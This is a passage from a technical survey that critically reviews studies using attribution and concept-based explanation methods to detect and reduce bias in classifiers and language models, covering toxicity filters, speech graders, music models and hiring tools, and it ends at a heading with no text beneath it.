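These experiments score an explanation by its precision, the share of its top k words that belong to the planted pattern, where k is the number of words in the pattern. They also record how many words an auditor has to read, starting from the top of the ranking, to find the whole pattern. If the two words of a pattern are in first and sixth place, the precision is 0.5 and the auditor has to read six words.

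Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly even with simple patterns. Choices such as the baseline, or whether to explain the model's probability or the raw score behind it, could change the results significantly. In one film review, integrated gradients gave the word "eastwood" a middling score, while LIME gave it the lowest score of any word and a version of the plain gradient gave it the highest. An auditor who suspected that the model reacted to particular names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

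A more recent experiment tested LIME and integrated gradients for false alarms. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, added the signal only after training, so the model could not have learned it. They put a bright pixel in the top left corner of images with a certain label. In tables, they made a column that was random during training follow the outcome in the test data. LIME, SHAP and several other methods then tended to shift importance towards the added signal.

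Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations justify the output after the fact instead of showing how the model reached it. Their numerical score is hard to interpret because it penalises attributions that change in step with the model's output, as faithful attributions often should. They also assume that the added signal leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A network can react to a bright pixel that it has never seen before, and highlighting the pixel would then be correct. Querying the network with and without the pixel would show which explanations were false alarms.

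## Explanations checked against measured unfairness

Planted biases provide ground truth, but only for artificial models. Researchers can also measure the unfairness of an ordinary model and check whether explanations identify the unfair decisions. Until recently, almost nobody did this on a large scale. In 2022, Balkır and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing papers and found only a handful that used explanation methods to investigate social bias. Nearly all of those explained a few examples as illustrations. Wang and colleagues then tested 16 variants of explanation methods on thousands of online comments.

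### Comparing attributions with the effect of a swap

The comments mention a race, gender or religion and come from two datasets labelled for toxicity. Wang and colleagues left out comments with slurs, because a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxicity, and asked three small chat models, such as Qwen3-4B, whether each comment was toxic.

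For every comment, they computed its individual unfairness, measured by swapping the group words, and the attribution of the group word. If a comment had several group words, they used the attribution with the largest absolute value, so a comment with +0.1 for "she" and −0.4 for "woman" would get −0.4.

They then calculated the correlation between the two numbers separately for each combination of group and predicted class, and averaged the absolute values. A high average means that comments with large attributions for group words tend to be those where a swap changes the prediction most. Because the average uses absolute values, even a useless method scores slightly above zero. With 4,000 predictions split evenly into four combinations, chance would give about 0.025.

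These are some of the results for racial bias in one of the datasets:

| Explanation | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

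Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how much the score changes. Attention uses the weights a language model applies when it combines information from different words. Wang and colleagues conclude that occlusion and the L2 variants are effective at identifying biased predictions. They found similar patterns with other models, with the second dataset and in a test on the sentiment of 1,000 tweets about men and women.

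Integrated gradients with the L2 norm is a fairly good guide to which of BERT's predictions are unfair but a weak one for Qwen3-4B, so "effective" fits the BERT results better. BERT's correlation of 0.57 means that the attributions account for about a third of the variation in unfairness, while Qwen3-4B's 0.25 means they account for about 6%.

LIME was not among the 16 variants, and the two methods most like it gave very different results. Occlusion removes words from the text, as LIME does, and was among the best methods. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression as LIME and was among the worst. But KernelSHAP may have done badly because it made too few queries. It took less than half as long as occlusion on both models, which suggests that it made less than half as many queries. Occlusion needs about one query per word, so KernelSHAP would have made fewer queries than there were words,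 too few to estimate a coefficient for each word. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 queries per LIME explanation, so KernelSHAP's low scores are weak evidence of how LIME would do with its usual settings.

### Why the mean does worse

Wang and colleagues attribute the mean's poor results to its dependence on the direction of each word's contribution, but the signs alone probably don't explain them. Occlusion also produces signed scores, and removing the signs hardly changed its correlations (0.62 and 0.66 for BERT, 0.27 and 0.26 for Qwen3-4B). Within one group and one predicted class, hiding the group word may usually move the score in the same direction, so the sign adds little information. The mean seems to do poorly because it adds up hundreds of positive and negative numbers for each word, and small errors in them can be larger than the total.

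On BERT, integrated gradients is less affected by this than the plain gradient (0.45 against 0.06), perhaps because of completeness, which makes its attributions sum to the difference between two model scores. This advantage disappears on Qwen3-4B. Autoregressive models like Qwen3-4B have no obvious neutral baseline, and a difference from an unsuitable baseline may have little to do with race.

Standard faithfulness tests remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's confidence falls, with a larger fall indicating a more faithful explanation. For integrated gradients on BERT, confidence fell more than twice as far with the mean as with the L2 norm (10.7 against 4.8), yet the L2 norm was better at detecting bias. Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between faithfulness and bias detection across the methods. They point out that faithfulness tests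 remove words of any kind, whereas individual unfairness is measured by replacing only the group words. An auditor who chooses a method for its faithfulness score may therefore choose one that detects bias poorly.

### Picking the fairest of several models

A developer often has several versions of a model and wants to deploy the least biased one. Wang and colleagues tested whether a developer could use explanations to choose it, using seven versions of each trained model and four of each chat model. One version in each set was the ordinary model, and the others used some form of bias reduction.

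They ranked the versions by the average size of the attributions for group words on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then compared this ranking with the versions' average individual unfairness on separate test comments. As a benchmark, they also ranked the versions by individual unfairness measured on the validation set.

No explanation method consistently matched the benchmark. For the chat models, direct measurement ranked all four versions correctly, although a random ranking would do so one time in 24. Some methods did well in some cases, such as the plain gradient with the L2 norm for race and religion in BERT, but a developer would not know in advance which method to trust. Wang and colleagues advise against using explanations to select models.

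They suggest that explanations can detect unfair predictions within one model but fail to rank different models by fairness, because reducing bias also changes the attributions. Suppose group words get attributions between 0 and 0.2 in one version of a model and between 0 and 0.6 in another. The largest attributions may mark the most unfair predictions in both versions, but the second is not necessarily three times as unfair, because the same attribution can correspond to a different effect in each.

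For group unfairness, neither the explanations nor direct measurement of the gaps between groups on the validation set predicted the gaps on the test set better than chance. A gap in false negatives depends only on the toxic comments in each group, and a few hundred comments contain too few of these for a precise estimate.

### Language models as judges

Developers could also ask a language model whether its own prediction is biased. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B predict the toxicity of 4,000 comments that mention race, then asked it whether stereotypes or biases had influenced each prediction. It answered yes for only 86. Those 86 had an average individual unfairness of 0.065 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for the rest, so the model flagged predictions that were less unfair than average.

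GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better when judging the same predictions. The 399 it flagged had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others. Asking for evidence also helped the smaller model, Qwen3-4B. When it had to name the five words that most influenced its answer, the predictions for which it named a group word averaged 3.55 points of unfairness, compared with 1.49 for the rest.

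Flagging the half of the predictions with the largest plain-gradient L2 norms for group words separated the more unfair predictions from the less unfair ones far better. The flagged half averaged 5.02 points of measured unfairness and the other half 0.09, so flagging caught about 98% of the total. The plain gradient is more useful as a coarse filter than its correlation of 0.32 suggests.

Part of this success may come from the model's confidence rather than its treatment of group words. When a model is almost certain, no single word changes its probability much, so both the gradients and the effects of a swap are small. If a swap lowers the raw score behind the probability by 0.5, a probability of 50% falls to 38%, but a probability of 99% falls only to 98.4%. If neutral words in the same comments predicted unfairness almost as well, the attributions would mainly be detecting the model's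 uncertainty.

The judges in this comparison are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. The results are a reason not to rely on a small model's account of its own bias, but they do not show how well a leading model would judge.

### What an explanation adds to direct measurement

Wang and colleagues needed a list of group words to know which attributions to examine. Anyone with such a list can swap the words and measure the unfairness directly, which is faster and more accurate. With two groups, a swap requires running the model twice. One run of Qwen3-4B took about 0.11 seconds, while integrated gradients took 1.8 seconds per comment and occlusion 4.2. When the words are already known, the explanation therefore adds nothing to the measurement. The experiment is mainly useful for testing whether attributions can be trusted where direct measurement is difficult.

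Attribution methods score every word, so they may draw attention to a bias that involves words nobody has listed. Direct tests can also go beyond obvious group words. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), for example, describes a way to swap people's names in real sentences, but the auditor still has to decide what to swap.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that an incomplete word list is enough. They measured gender bias with 222 words for each gender, and the correlations hardly changed when they looked only at the attributions of pronouns such as "he" and "her". This is encouraging for biases that involve familiar words. But the pronouns were on the list from the start, so the result doesn't show that an auditor could discover a bias carried entirely by unfamiliar words.

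Swapping can also miss a bias that affects all the groups being swapped. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compared several ways of altering comments to test a toxicity classifier. On average, swapping one group for another lowered the toxicity score by 0.08, deleting words lowered it by 0.17, and rewriting the comment with a language model lowered it by 0.15. For ten comments that mention Judaism, swapping lowered the score by only 0.04, possibly because the classifier treats every mention of religion as similarly toxic. LIME and occlusion could reveal such a bias, but so could deleting the words and querying the model again.

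Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, approach the question mathematically. An auditor wants to know whether a particular feature ever changes a model's decision. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision for a share ε of all pairs, the probability of missing it in n pairs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The number of pairs needed to keep this probability below δ is therefore about

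n = ln(1/δ) / ε

For a feature that matters in 1% of pairs and a 5% risk of missing it, the auditor needs about 300 pairs.

An explanation can greatly reduce the number of queries needed, or not reduce it at all. Yadav and colleagues prove that for a linear model, a single counterfactual explanation, the closest input that receives the opposite decision, is enough. Each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. An anchor, by contrast, describes a region of inputs that all receive the same decision, and in the worst case it may add no information beyond the decision itself. In the researchers' experiments, typical anchors did reduce the number of queries.

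Yadav and colleagues did not analyse LIME or integrated gradients. For a linear model, both would also reveal the weights, provided LIME takes enough samples and integrated gradients uses a baseline that differs from the input in every feature. For complex models, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out such a guarantee for integrated gradients. The reduction in queries also depends on the lender or employer returning honest explanations, which Yadav and colleagues assume.

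### Equal outcomes with different reasons

Attributions can also reveal differences in how a model treats two groups when their average scores are equal. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) shows that a small gap in a model's output can hide large differences in attributions, because positive and negative differences cancel. Suppose groups A and B have the same average score among applicants who would repay, but compared with group B, group A gains 0.1 points from income and loses 0.1 points because of the marked district. Ignoring sign, the attributions differ by a total of 0.2 points.

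Whether this is unfair depends on why it happens. Popoola and Sheppard would call a model procedurally biased if it approved two applicants who differ only in their group but penalised one of them more heavily for debt. In the example, though, the lender could be applying one formula to everyone, and the groups could differ in income and address. It is still useful to know about the cancellation, because if group A's incomes fell, the effect of the district would show.

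*Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) found the reverse in models that screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The models' performance differed between demographic groups, but their attribution maps highlighted similar parts of the retina for all of them. However, the comparison included only correctly classified images. It therefore excluded the errors that make performance worse for one group, and the maps for the misclassified images might have looked different. An auditor looking for the cause of an error gap should also generate explanations for the misclassified cases.

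### After training to lower the attributions

Developers can also use attributions during training. Wang and colleagues trained models with a penalty on the attributions of group words to try to make predictions less biased. When they applied this method to racial bias in BERT using integrated gradients, one version reduced the gap between groups in missed toxic comments from 8.9 points to 2.1, and average individual unfairness from 3.6 to 3.0, but the gap in accuracy grew from 1.6 points to 3.3. Balkır and colleagues caution that removing a model's reliance on group words resembles deleting the protected attribute from the data and may have the same weaknesses.

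Low attributions in such a model could wrongly reassure an auditor, so Wang and colleagues repeated their detection test on the retrained models. Occlusion and most of the L2 variants identified unfair predictions about as well as before. Integrated gradients became less reliable when training had penalised gradient-based attributions, and attention performed much worse.

These results depend on using a correlation, which compares comments within one model. If training shrinks every attribution for a group word to a tenth of its size, the correlation with unfairness stays the same. An auditor who flags every comment with an attribution above 0.1 would then flag far fewer comments, even if the predictions were just as unfair. The attributions can therefore still help rank a retrained model's decisions for closer inspection, but smaller attributions are not evidence that the model has become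 fair.

Wang and colleagues trained these models to be less biased, not to deceive. Balkır and colleagues warn that a developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations conceal discrimination.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

Even without deception, an explanation method can favour certain words or positions regardless of what they contribute. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by training BERT and ModernBERT, a newer version, on meaningless sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. The models had nothing to learn, and their accuracy stayed near chance. An explanation method with no preference should therefore rank each position highest in about 5% of the test sequences.

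Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over three datasets and both models, it was 0.39 for the plain gradient, 0.14 for LIME and 0.13 for integrated gradients. On the same scale, preferences between kinds of words or punctuation marks averaged 0.22 for the plain gradient and just under 0.1 for the other two. In one experiment with ModernBERT, integrated gradients ranked full stops above commas.

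Some of these preferences may be faithful, because even a network trained on random labels might really respond more to the first word. But the methods disagreed about the same networks, so the networks cannot be the only cause.

The researchers also trained models to recognise statements of cause and effect, and the models did so almost perfectly. Each test text had three sentences, either all with such a statement or all without, and the researchers tested the models on all six possible orders. For BERT, the highest-ranked word was somewhat more likely to be in the last sentence than in the others, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT and texts with causal statements, the preference for particular sentence positions was almost zero with LIME (0.01) and 0.11 with a variant of SHAP.

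An explanation method that favours the first word of a sentence could distort a bias audit. Comments about a group often begin with its name, so the method would highlight the name even when the model ignores it. An auditor can check for this by moving the name elsewhere in the sentence, or by seeing what attribution a neutral word such as "people" gets in the same position.

In the random-label experiments, the usual faithfulness tests gave results near zero for every method, so they did not reveal even the plain gradient's strong tendency to select certain positions. Comparing the methods was more informative, because in all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose selected positions differed most from the others' also had the least even spread. A method whose results differ from all the others' therefore deserves extra suspicion, though agreement between methods does not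 prove them right.

### Explanations of unequal quality

An audit can also go wrong if explanations are better for some groups than for others. Suppose a model makes 100 biased decisions about women and 100 about men, and the explanations reveal 90 of those about women but only 60 of those about men. The auditor would conclude that the model is more biased against women, although it made the same number of biased decisions about each group.

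*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) began the study of differences in explanation quality between groups, using three datasets and six explanation methods. It found these differences more often in complex, non-linear models, and more often with integrated gradients and SHAP than with some other methods.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended this work to text. They applied six explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, to five language models and scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. Many of their sentences came in pairs that differed only in gender, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital".

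The scores differed significantly by gender in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run. In 54.8% the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which the researchers call considerable. This share was 57% for LIME and 49% for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients had the lowest share of the six methods, in contrast to the earlier study. The threshold is modest, since a difference of that size means that a randomly chosen explanation from the better-served gender scores better than one from the other about 56% of the time.

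To rule out biased training data as the cause, Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentence pairs. More than 80% of the runs still had significant differences, and the researchers conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute. But the models' task was to identify gender, so every difference between male and female sentences was also a difference between the two classes. A network might recognise one class by its words and treat the other as the default, which could make one class easier to explain even with balanced data.

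The differences also did not consistently disadvantage women. In the models trained from scratch, explanations for female sentences tended to score better on several measures. Before comparing the bias found against two groups, an auditor should therefore measure explanation quality for each group in the model being audited.

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured how well explanations of hate speech predictions match the words people marked as hateful. For integrated gradients with BERT, the match was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees, where 1 is perfect. With SHAP, the match was best for posts about Arabs and worst for posts about Jewish people, so which group has the worst match depends on the method. The estimates are less certain for small groups such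 as refugees.

These scores measure plausibility (agreement with human judgement), not faithfulness to the model. If a model flags a post because it mentions refugees, a faithful explanation should highlight "refugees" even if people marked only the insult. A poor match could then mean that the explanation has exposed a bias. Plausibility is also an unreliable sign of fairness. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained text classifiers using various methods to reduce bias or make explanations more plausible, and found that fairness and plausibility were unrelated.

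## Audits of models whose bias was not known beforehand

Most auditors examine a model that somebody else trained, without knowing whether it is biased or against whom. They have no planted bias to check an explanation against, so when an explanation points to gender or race, they need other evidence that it is right. Researchers have audited image networks, comment filters, exam graders and hiring tools under these conditions. Some tested their findings directly on the model's decisions, while others offered no independent check.

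### Agreement with earlier suspicions

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Neither had class labels for gender or race, but the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one race concept was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball". The signal for race grew stronger in layers closer to the final prediction.

The result for ping-pong balls agreed with an earlier qualitative study by Stock and Cisse (2017), but the result for aprons had no such support. Neither result shows who is affected. The network may use the presence of a woman as evidence of an apron and still recognise aprons on men well. An auditor could check this by comparing how often it recognises aprons on women and on men.

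The same paper includes a better check, although it does not concern a protected attribute. A medical network graded diabetic eye disease on a scale from 0 to 4. For level 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. The network also often misclassified level 1 as level 2. TCAV had not used these errors, so they are independent evidence for its result.

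*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) analysed a language model's recommendations on whether to call back women who apply for advertised jobs. It used Lasso, the regression LIME uses to select features, but fitted it to many job postings at once to find words that predict the model's callback probability for women. Of 6,180 words, 4,554 (about 74%) also appeared in an earlier list of gendered words from a different job portal. This overlap is meaningful only if it exceeds the overlap for ordinary words in job postings, and if the words lean towards the same gender in both lists.

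Agreement with expectations is weak evidence in general. Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs too inaccurate to use could still produce medically plausible scores.

### Testing whether the output changes

In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) audited a public RoBERTa-based classifier of toxic comments, which its developer had already trained to reduce bias against identity groups. They compared TCAV scores with changes in the model's predictions to find out whether it used sentiment in the same way for every group.

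They defined each level of sentiment with short sentences such as "They are terrible", using 100 adjectives per level. Writing the sentences themselves let them avoid the unwanted differences that come with collected photographs. They averaged the activations of 50 sentences to get each CAV, made 100 CAVs per concept, and computed TCAV scores on 1,000 random tweets. Then they added the sentences to random tweets and measured how much the predicted probability of toxicity rose:

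| Sentiment of the added sentence | TCAV score | Rise in probability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 22 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 12 |
| Neutral | 0 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −1 |

The two measures agree well here, but they disagreed when the researchers mixed very negative and very positive sentences into a single concept. The mixture raised the probability by 11 points on average, yet its TCAV score was only 0.01. Nejadgholi and colleagues count the low score in TCAV's favour, because the mixture is not a coherent concept. But if an auditor uses a concept such as "religious people" that combines groups the model treats differently, its TCAV score can hide a strong effect on one of them.

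Next, they replaced "they" with the names of groups. These are some of the TCAV scores for toxicity:

| Subject of the sentence | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

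According to these scores, even "Black people are wonderful" pushes a comment towards the toxic class, while an insult to disabled people has almost no effect. For the separate class "threat", only the subject "Muslims" had a clear score (0.33 with very negative adjectives).

The differences between groups are large and hard to explain without bias. But Nejadgholi and colleagues reported changes in probability only for the sentences about "they", so the main finding lacks a check that the preliminary one has. A TCAV score of 0.92 could correspond to a rise in probability of one percentage point or forty. The classifier is public, so anyone can measure the rise by adding "Black people are wonderful" to some tweets and running the classifier on them.

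### Singers' gender in music models

In *Beyond Genre* (2025), Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur of the company Cyanite used more than 22,000 tracks to test whether a singer's gender or language affects how four public models represent genre. The models turn recordings into lists of numbers for search, tagging and other tasks.

The four music models make no decisions themselves, so they have no class score whose gradient TCAV could use. Gebhardt and colleagues instead trained classifiers to recognise female singers and calculated the share of tracks in each genre that the classifiers labelled female. Since they balanced the test tracks by gender, they treated any consistent departure from 0.5 as a sign of bias. For the model MERT, the share was well below 0.5 for metal, rock and hip-hop, and above it for R&B and soul. The share for classical music was below 0.5 in MERT but above it in the other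 three models.

With balanced test tracks, a perfect classifier would label exactly half the tracks in every genre female, so only mistakes can move the share away from 0.5. A classifier that is wrong about 20% of the tracks in a genre can produce a share anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Lower accuracy therefore makes strong scores possible, as with MuQ-MuLan, whose strong scores Gebhardt and colleagues found notable given its less accurate classifiers. Whisper's classifier for Portuguese was almost perfect, so its scores had to be close to 0.5. The scores do show which kind of mistake is more common. For example, MERT's representation makes women in metal easier to mistake for men than men for women.

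In a ranking experiment that came closer to a real decision, the researchers trained a CAV for hip-hop in MuQ-MuLan and used it to rank hip-hop tracks, half of them by women. Men were strongly over-represented in the top half, so a search tool that ranked tracks this way would favour them. Blending in the CAV for female vocals steadily reduced the men's share. This correction is useful, but it is not further evidence of bias, because ranking by "female vocals" would move women up in an unbiased model too.

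### Two conditions for a potential bias in exam graders

Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, call an irrelevant concept a potential bias only if a classifier can detect it from the activations and its direction aligns with the direction that raises the score.

They audited two systems that grade spoken English. One uses BERT to grade a transcript of the answer, and the other uses Whisper to process the sound as well. The data included 1,657 people who had taken a business English exam, with human examiners' scores from 0 to 6. To measure alignment, the researchers averaged

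B = 1 − cos θ

over all speakers, where θ is the angle between the concept's direction and the gradient of the score. If B is 1, a small shift towards the concept leaves the score unchanged. A value below 1 means that the shift raises the score, and a value above 1 means that it lowers it.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy (guessing would score 50%) and B for the second layer analysed in BERT and the first in Whisper. The gap is the difference in human scores between people with and without the trait.

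| Concept | Human score gap | BERT accuracy | BERT B | Whisper accuracy | Whisper B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.00 | 51.8% | 1.11 | 85.0% | 1.02 |
| Dutch speaker | +0.82 | 65.6% | 0.52 | 88.5% | 0.96 |
| Gujarati speaker | −0.45 | 66.4% | 1.10 | 88.9% | 1.00 |

Labroo and colleagues conclude that the Whisper grader encodes much more about the speakers than the BERT grader but hardly uses it, while the BERT grader's scores depend more on the speakers' first language. An auditor who looked only at what a classifier could read from each grader would therefore have wrongly suspected the Whisper grader.

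However, the accuracies come from the training set. The Whisper layer has 2,048 units, more than the number of speakers, so a linear classifier can separate the speakers even if they are labelled at random. The researchers penalised large weights, which limits this problem, but accuracy on new speakers would be much better evidence that the layer encodes gender.

The values of B are also hard to compare between layers. In a layer with d units, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about ±1/√d, which is ±0.22 for the BERT layer, with its 20 units, and ±0.02 for the Whisper layer. By this rough standard, BERT's value of 1.11 for "female" is unremarkable, and the classifier could barely recognise gender in that layer. The values for Dutch speakers, 0.52 in BERT and 0.96 in Whisper, both differ from 1 by about twice the typical amount.

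The gap in human scores, which is the independent check here, complicates the finding about Dutch speakers. They spoke better English on average, so their CAV may partly represent proficiency, which a grader ought to reward. Labroo and colleagues therefore do not treat the alignment as proof of unfairness. An auditor could separate the two explanations by checking whether the grader favours Dutch speakers over others with the same human score. Labroo and colleagues mention an earlier audit of a simpler grader (Wei, Gales and Knill, 2021), in which the concepts that CAVs flagged did correspond to bias on expert-scored tests.

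They also tried to find cleaner directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, most of them zero at any one time. This made the concepts easier to read but weakened their alignment with the score. For Dutch speakers in the BERT layer, B rose from 0.52 to 0.92, so an auditor who used only this version would have seen almost no effect.

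### Comparing concepts without test cases

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, propose BiasLens, a method for finding bias in a language model without running it on any test cases. To examine "doctor", for example, BiasLens first uses GPT-4o to write sentences about doctors and trains a CAV at every layer of the audited model. It then pushes the model's activations along these CAVs until a classifier is 99.9% sure that the concept is present, and records which features of a sparse autoencoder change. These changes form a vector for "doctor". After repeating the process for "male" and "female", it computes

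bias = | cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female) |

If the cosines are 0.50 and 0.38, the bias is 0.12.

To validate the method, Gao and colleagues ranked concepts by BiasLens and by six ordinary measures of bias. Their abstract reports a rank correlation above 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The full results are much more mixed:

| Ordinary measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
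|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in F1, a measure of accuracy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Associations between sentences | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Predictability of gendered sentences | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Only four of the 18 correlations exceed 0.85. The first four measures cover only six concepts, such as food and service in reviews. They concern links with positive or negative sentiment rather than protected groups. Two unrelated rankings of six items correlate at 0.77 or more, positively or negatively, about 10% of the time. The results therefore do not show that BiasLens can replace ordinary measures.

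Gao and colleagues then looked for biases that nobody had measured. In Gemma 2 2B, the score for men and women was 0.117 with the concept "pain", and the score for public and private insurance was 0.113 with "surgery". They conclude that a patient's insurance status can bias the model's diagnoses, but their experiment compares vectors and includes no diagnoses. The score also has no sign, so it cannot show which kind of insurance the model associates with surgery. Giving the model the same patient record with each kind of insurance could test the conclusion.

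### Using LIME to check LIME

In *LimeOut*, Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020) used LIME to detect unfairness and to confirm that they had reduced it. LimeOut explains a set of cases chosen by SP-LIME and combines the explanations into one ranking of features. If sensitive features are among the top ten, it treats the model as unfair. It then trains a separate new model with each of these sensitive features removed, plus one with all of them removed, and averages the predictions of the new models.

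For a logistic regression on the Adult census data, the ranking included marital status, race and sex, with contributions of 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8. After the procedure, the contribution of sex fell to 0.5, and the other two were no longer in the top ten. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.2%.

The top-ten rule is a weak test here because the dataset has only 14 features, and a random ranking would put at least one of the three sensitive features in the top ten about 99% of the time. Part of the improvement also follows from LimeOut's design. Each sensitive feature is an input to only two of the four models that LimeOut averages, so its contribution should fall by about half whatever else changes. For example, in a model of German credit risk, the contribution of being a foreign worker fell from 5.4 to 2.6.

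The ranking can miss information about sex that a model gets from other features. In a random forest trained on the Adult data, the contribution of sex fell from 1.24 to 0.31, but that of relationship status rose from 0.22 to 0.41. Relationship status often reveals sex, so the model may have recovered some of that information. Bhargava and colleagues did not report how often each model predicted a high income for women and for men, so their results do not show whether women fared better. *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography* (2022) applied the same procedure to demographic data and also used LIME to assess fairness.

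*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021) applied LIME to a neural network trained on the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants' records. For one person whom the network labelled high risk, LIME listed prior offences, the length of a jail stay and not being over 45, but not race. Bhargava and colleagues recount that the news organisation ProPublica found a racial disparity in the commercial COMPAS tool. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool was almost twice as likely to label Black defendants high risk as white ones. ProPublica found this by comparing error rates across thousands of people. An explanation of one decision cannot show such a difference, even if it is perfectly faithful to the model.

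### Removing suspicious words and retraining

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They hid names, replaced words such as "he" and "father" with female equivalents, and trained language models to guess each applicant's gender. They then used SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, to find the words that influenced the guesses, such as "emotional" and "humanitarian", which were commonly associated with letters for women. To test this explanation, they removed the words it highlighted.

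When the researchers removed the highlighted words and retrained the models, accuracy fell by up to 5.5%. This supports the explanation, since removing irrelevant words should have little effect on accuracy. The retrained models still predicted gender better than chance, so the highlighted words carried only part of the information.

The reported accuracy alone does not establish that last claim. The best model was right about 68% of the time after the obvious gender words were removed, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "male" would do slightly better. Alexander and colleagues give more weight to a measure that counts both genders equally. Their models did not select applicants, so the study is evidence that letters contain proxies for gender, but not that any admissions system uses them.

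Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, apply integrated gradients to models that score CVs. They used two sets of scores for 24,000 synthetic profiles, one fair and one biased by gender, and trained models based on BERT and RoBERTa on the biased set. The bias in the scores was added deliberately, but nobody had chosen which words the models would learn it from.

Peña and colleagues use integrated gradients to list the most influential words in the biographies. They remove words that reveal gender or seem unrelated to the job, retrain the model and repeat. They report that their framework, which also includes a method that doesn't use explanations, prevents the models from reproducing the bias. The fair scores provide an independent check, because a corrected model should match them equally well for women and men. Real employers don't have such scores and must rely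 on past decisions, which may be biased.

### Removing race and gender from the activations

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether language models use race and gender by neutralising both inside the network and checking whether hiring decisions changed. They first measured the bias directly by giving each model the same CVs with names that suggested different races and genders, and asking whether to interview the candidate.

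The models showed little bias when given a simple request and an instruction not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Adding Meta's name, location and culture description increased the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11.

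To neutralise gender, Karvonen and Marks took the difference between a model's average activations for the two genders in a separate set of short texts. This is close to a relative CAV computed as a difference of means, except that they also adjusted for how much each unit's activation varies. If u is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation vector v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

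where v · u measures how far v lies along the gender direction and b is the midpoint between the two genders' averages. Every input then has the same neutral value along u, while everything perpendicular to u stays the same. They did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every token.

In the earlier two-unit network, the average activations were (3, 4) for women and (4, 3) for men. The executive score was 0.6a₁ − 0.3a₂, so women scored 0.6 on average and men 1.5. The gender direction is about (−0.71, 0.71), and b is 0. The replacement moves both average activations to (3.5, 3.5), which removes the gap by giving both groups an average score of 1.05.

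Neutralising race and gender in the four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested reduced the gaps in interview rates, always to below 2.5 percentage points and usually to below 1.

### Why the intervention is stronger evidence than a TCAV score

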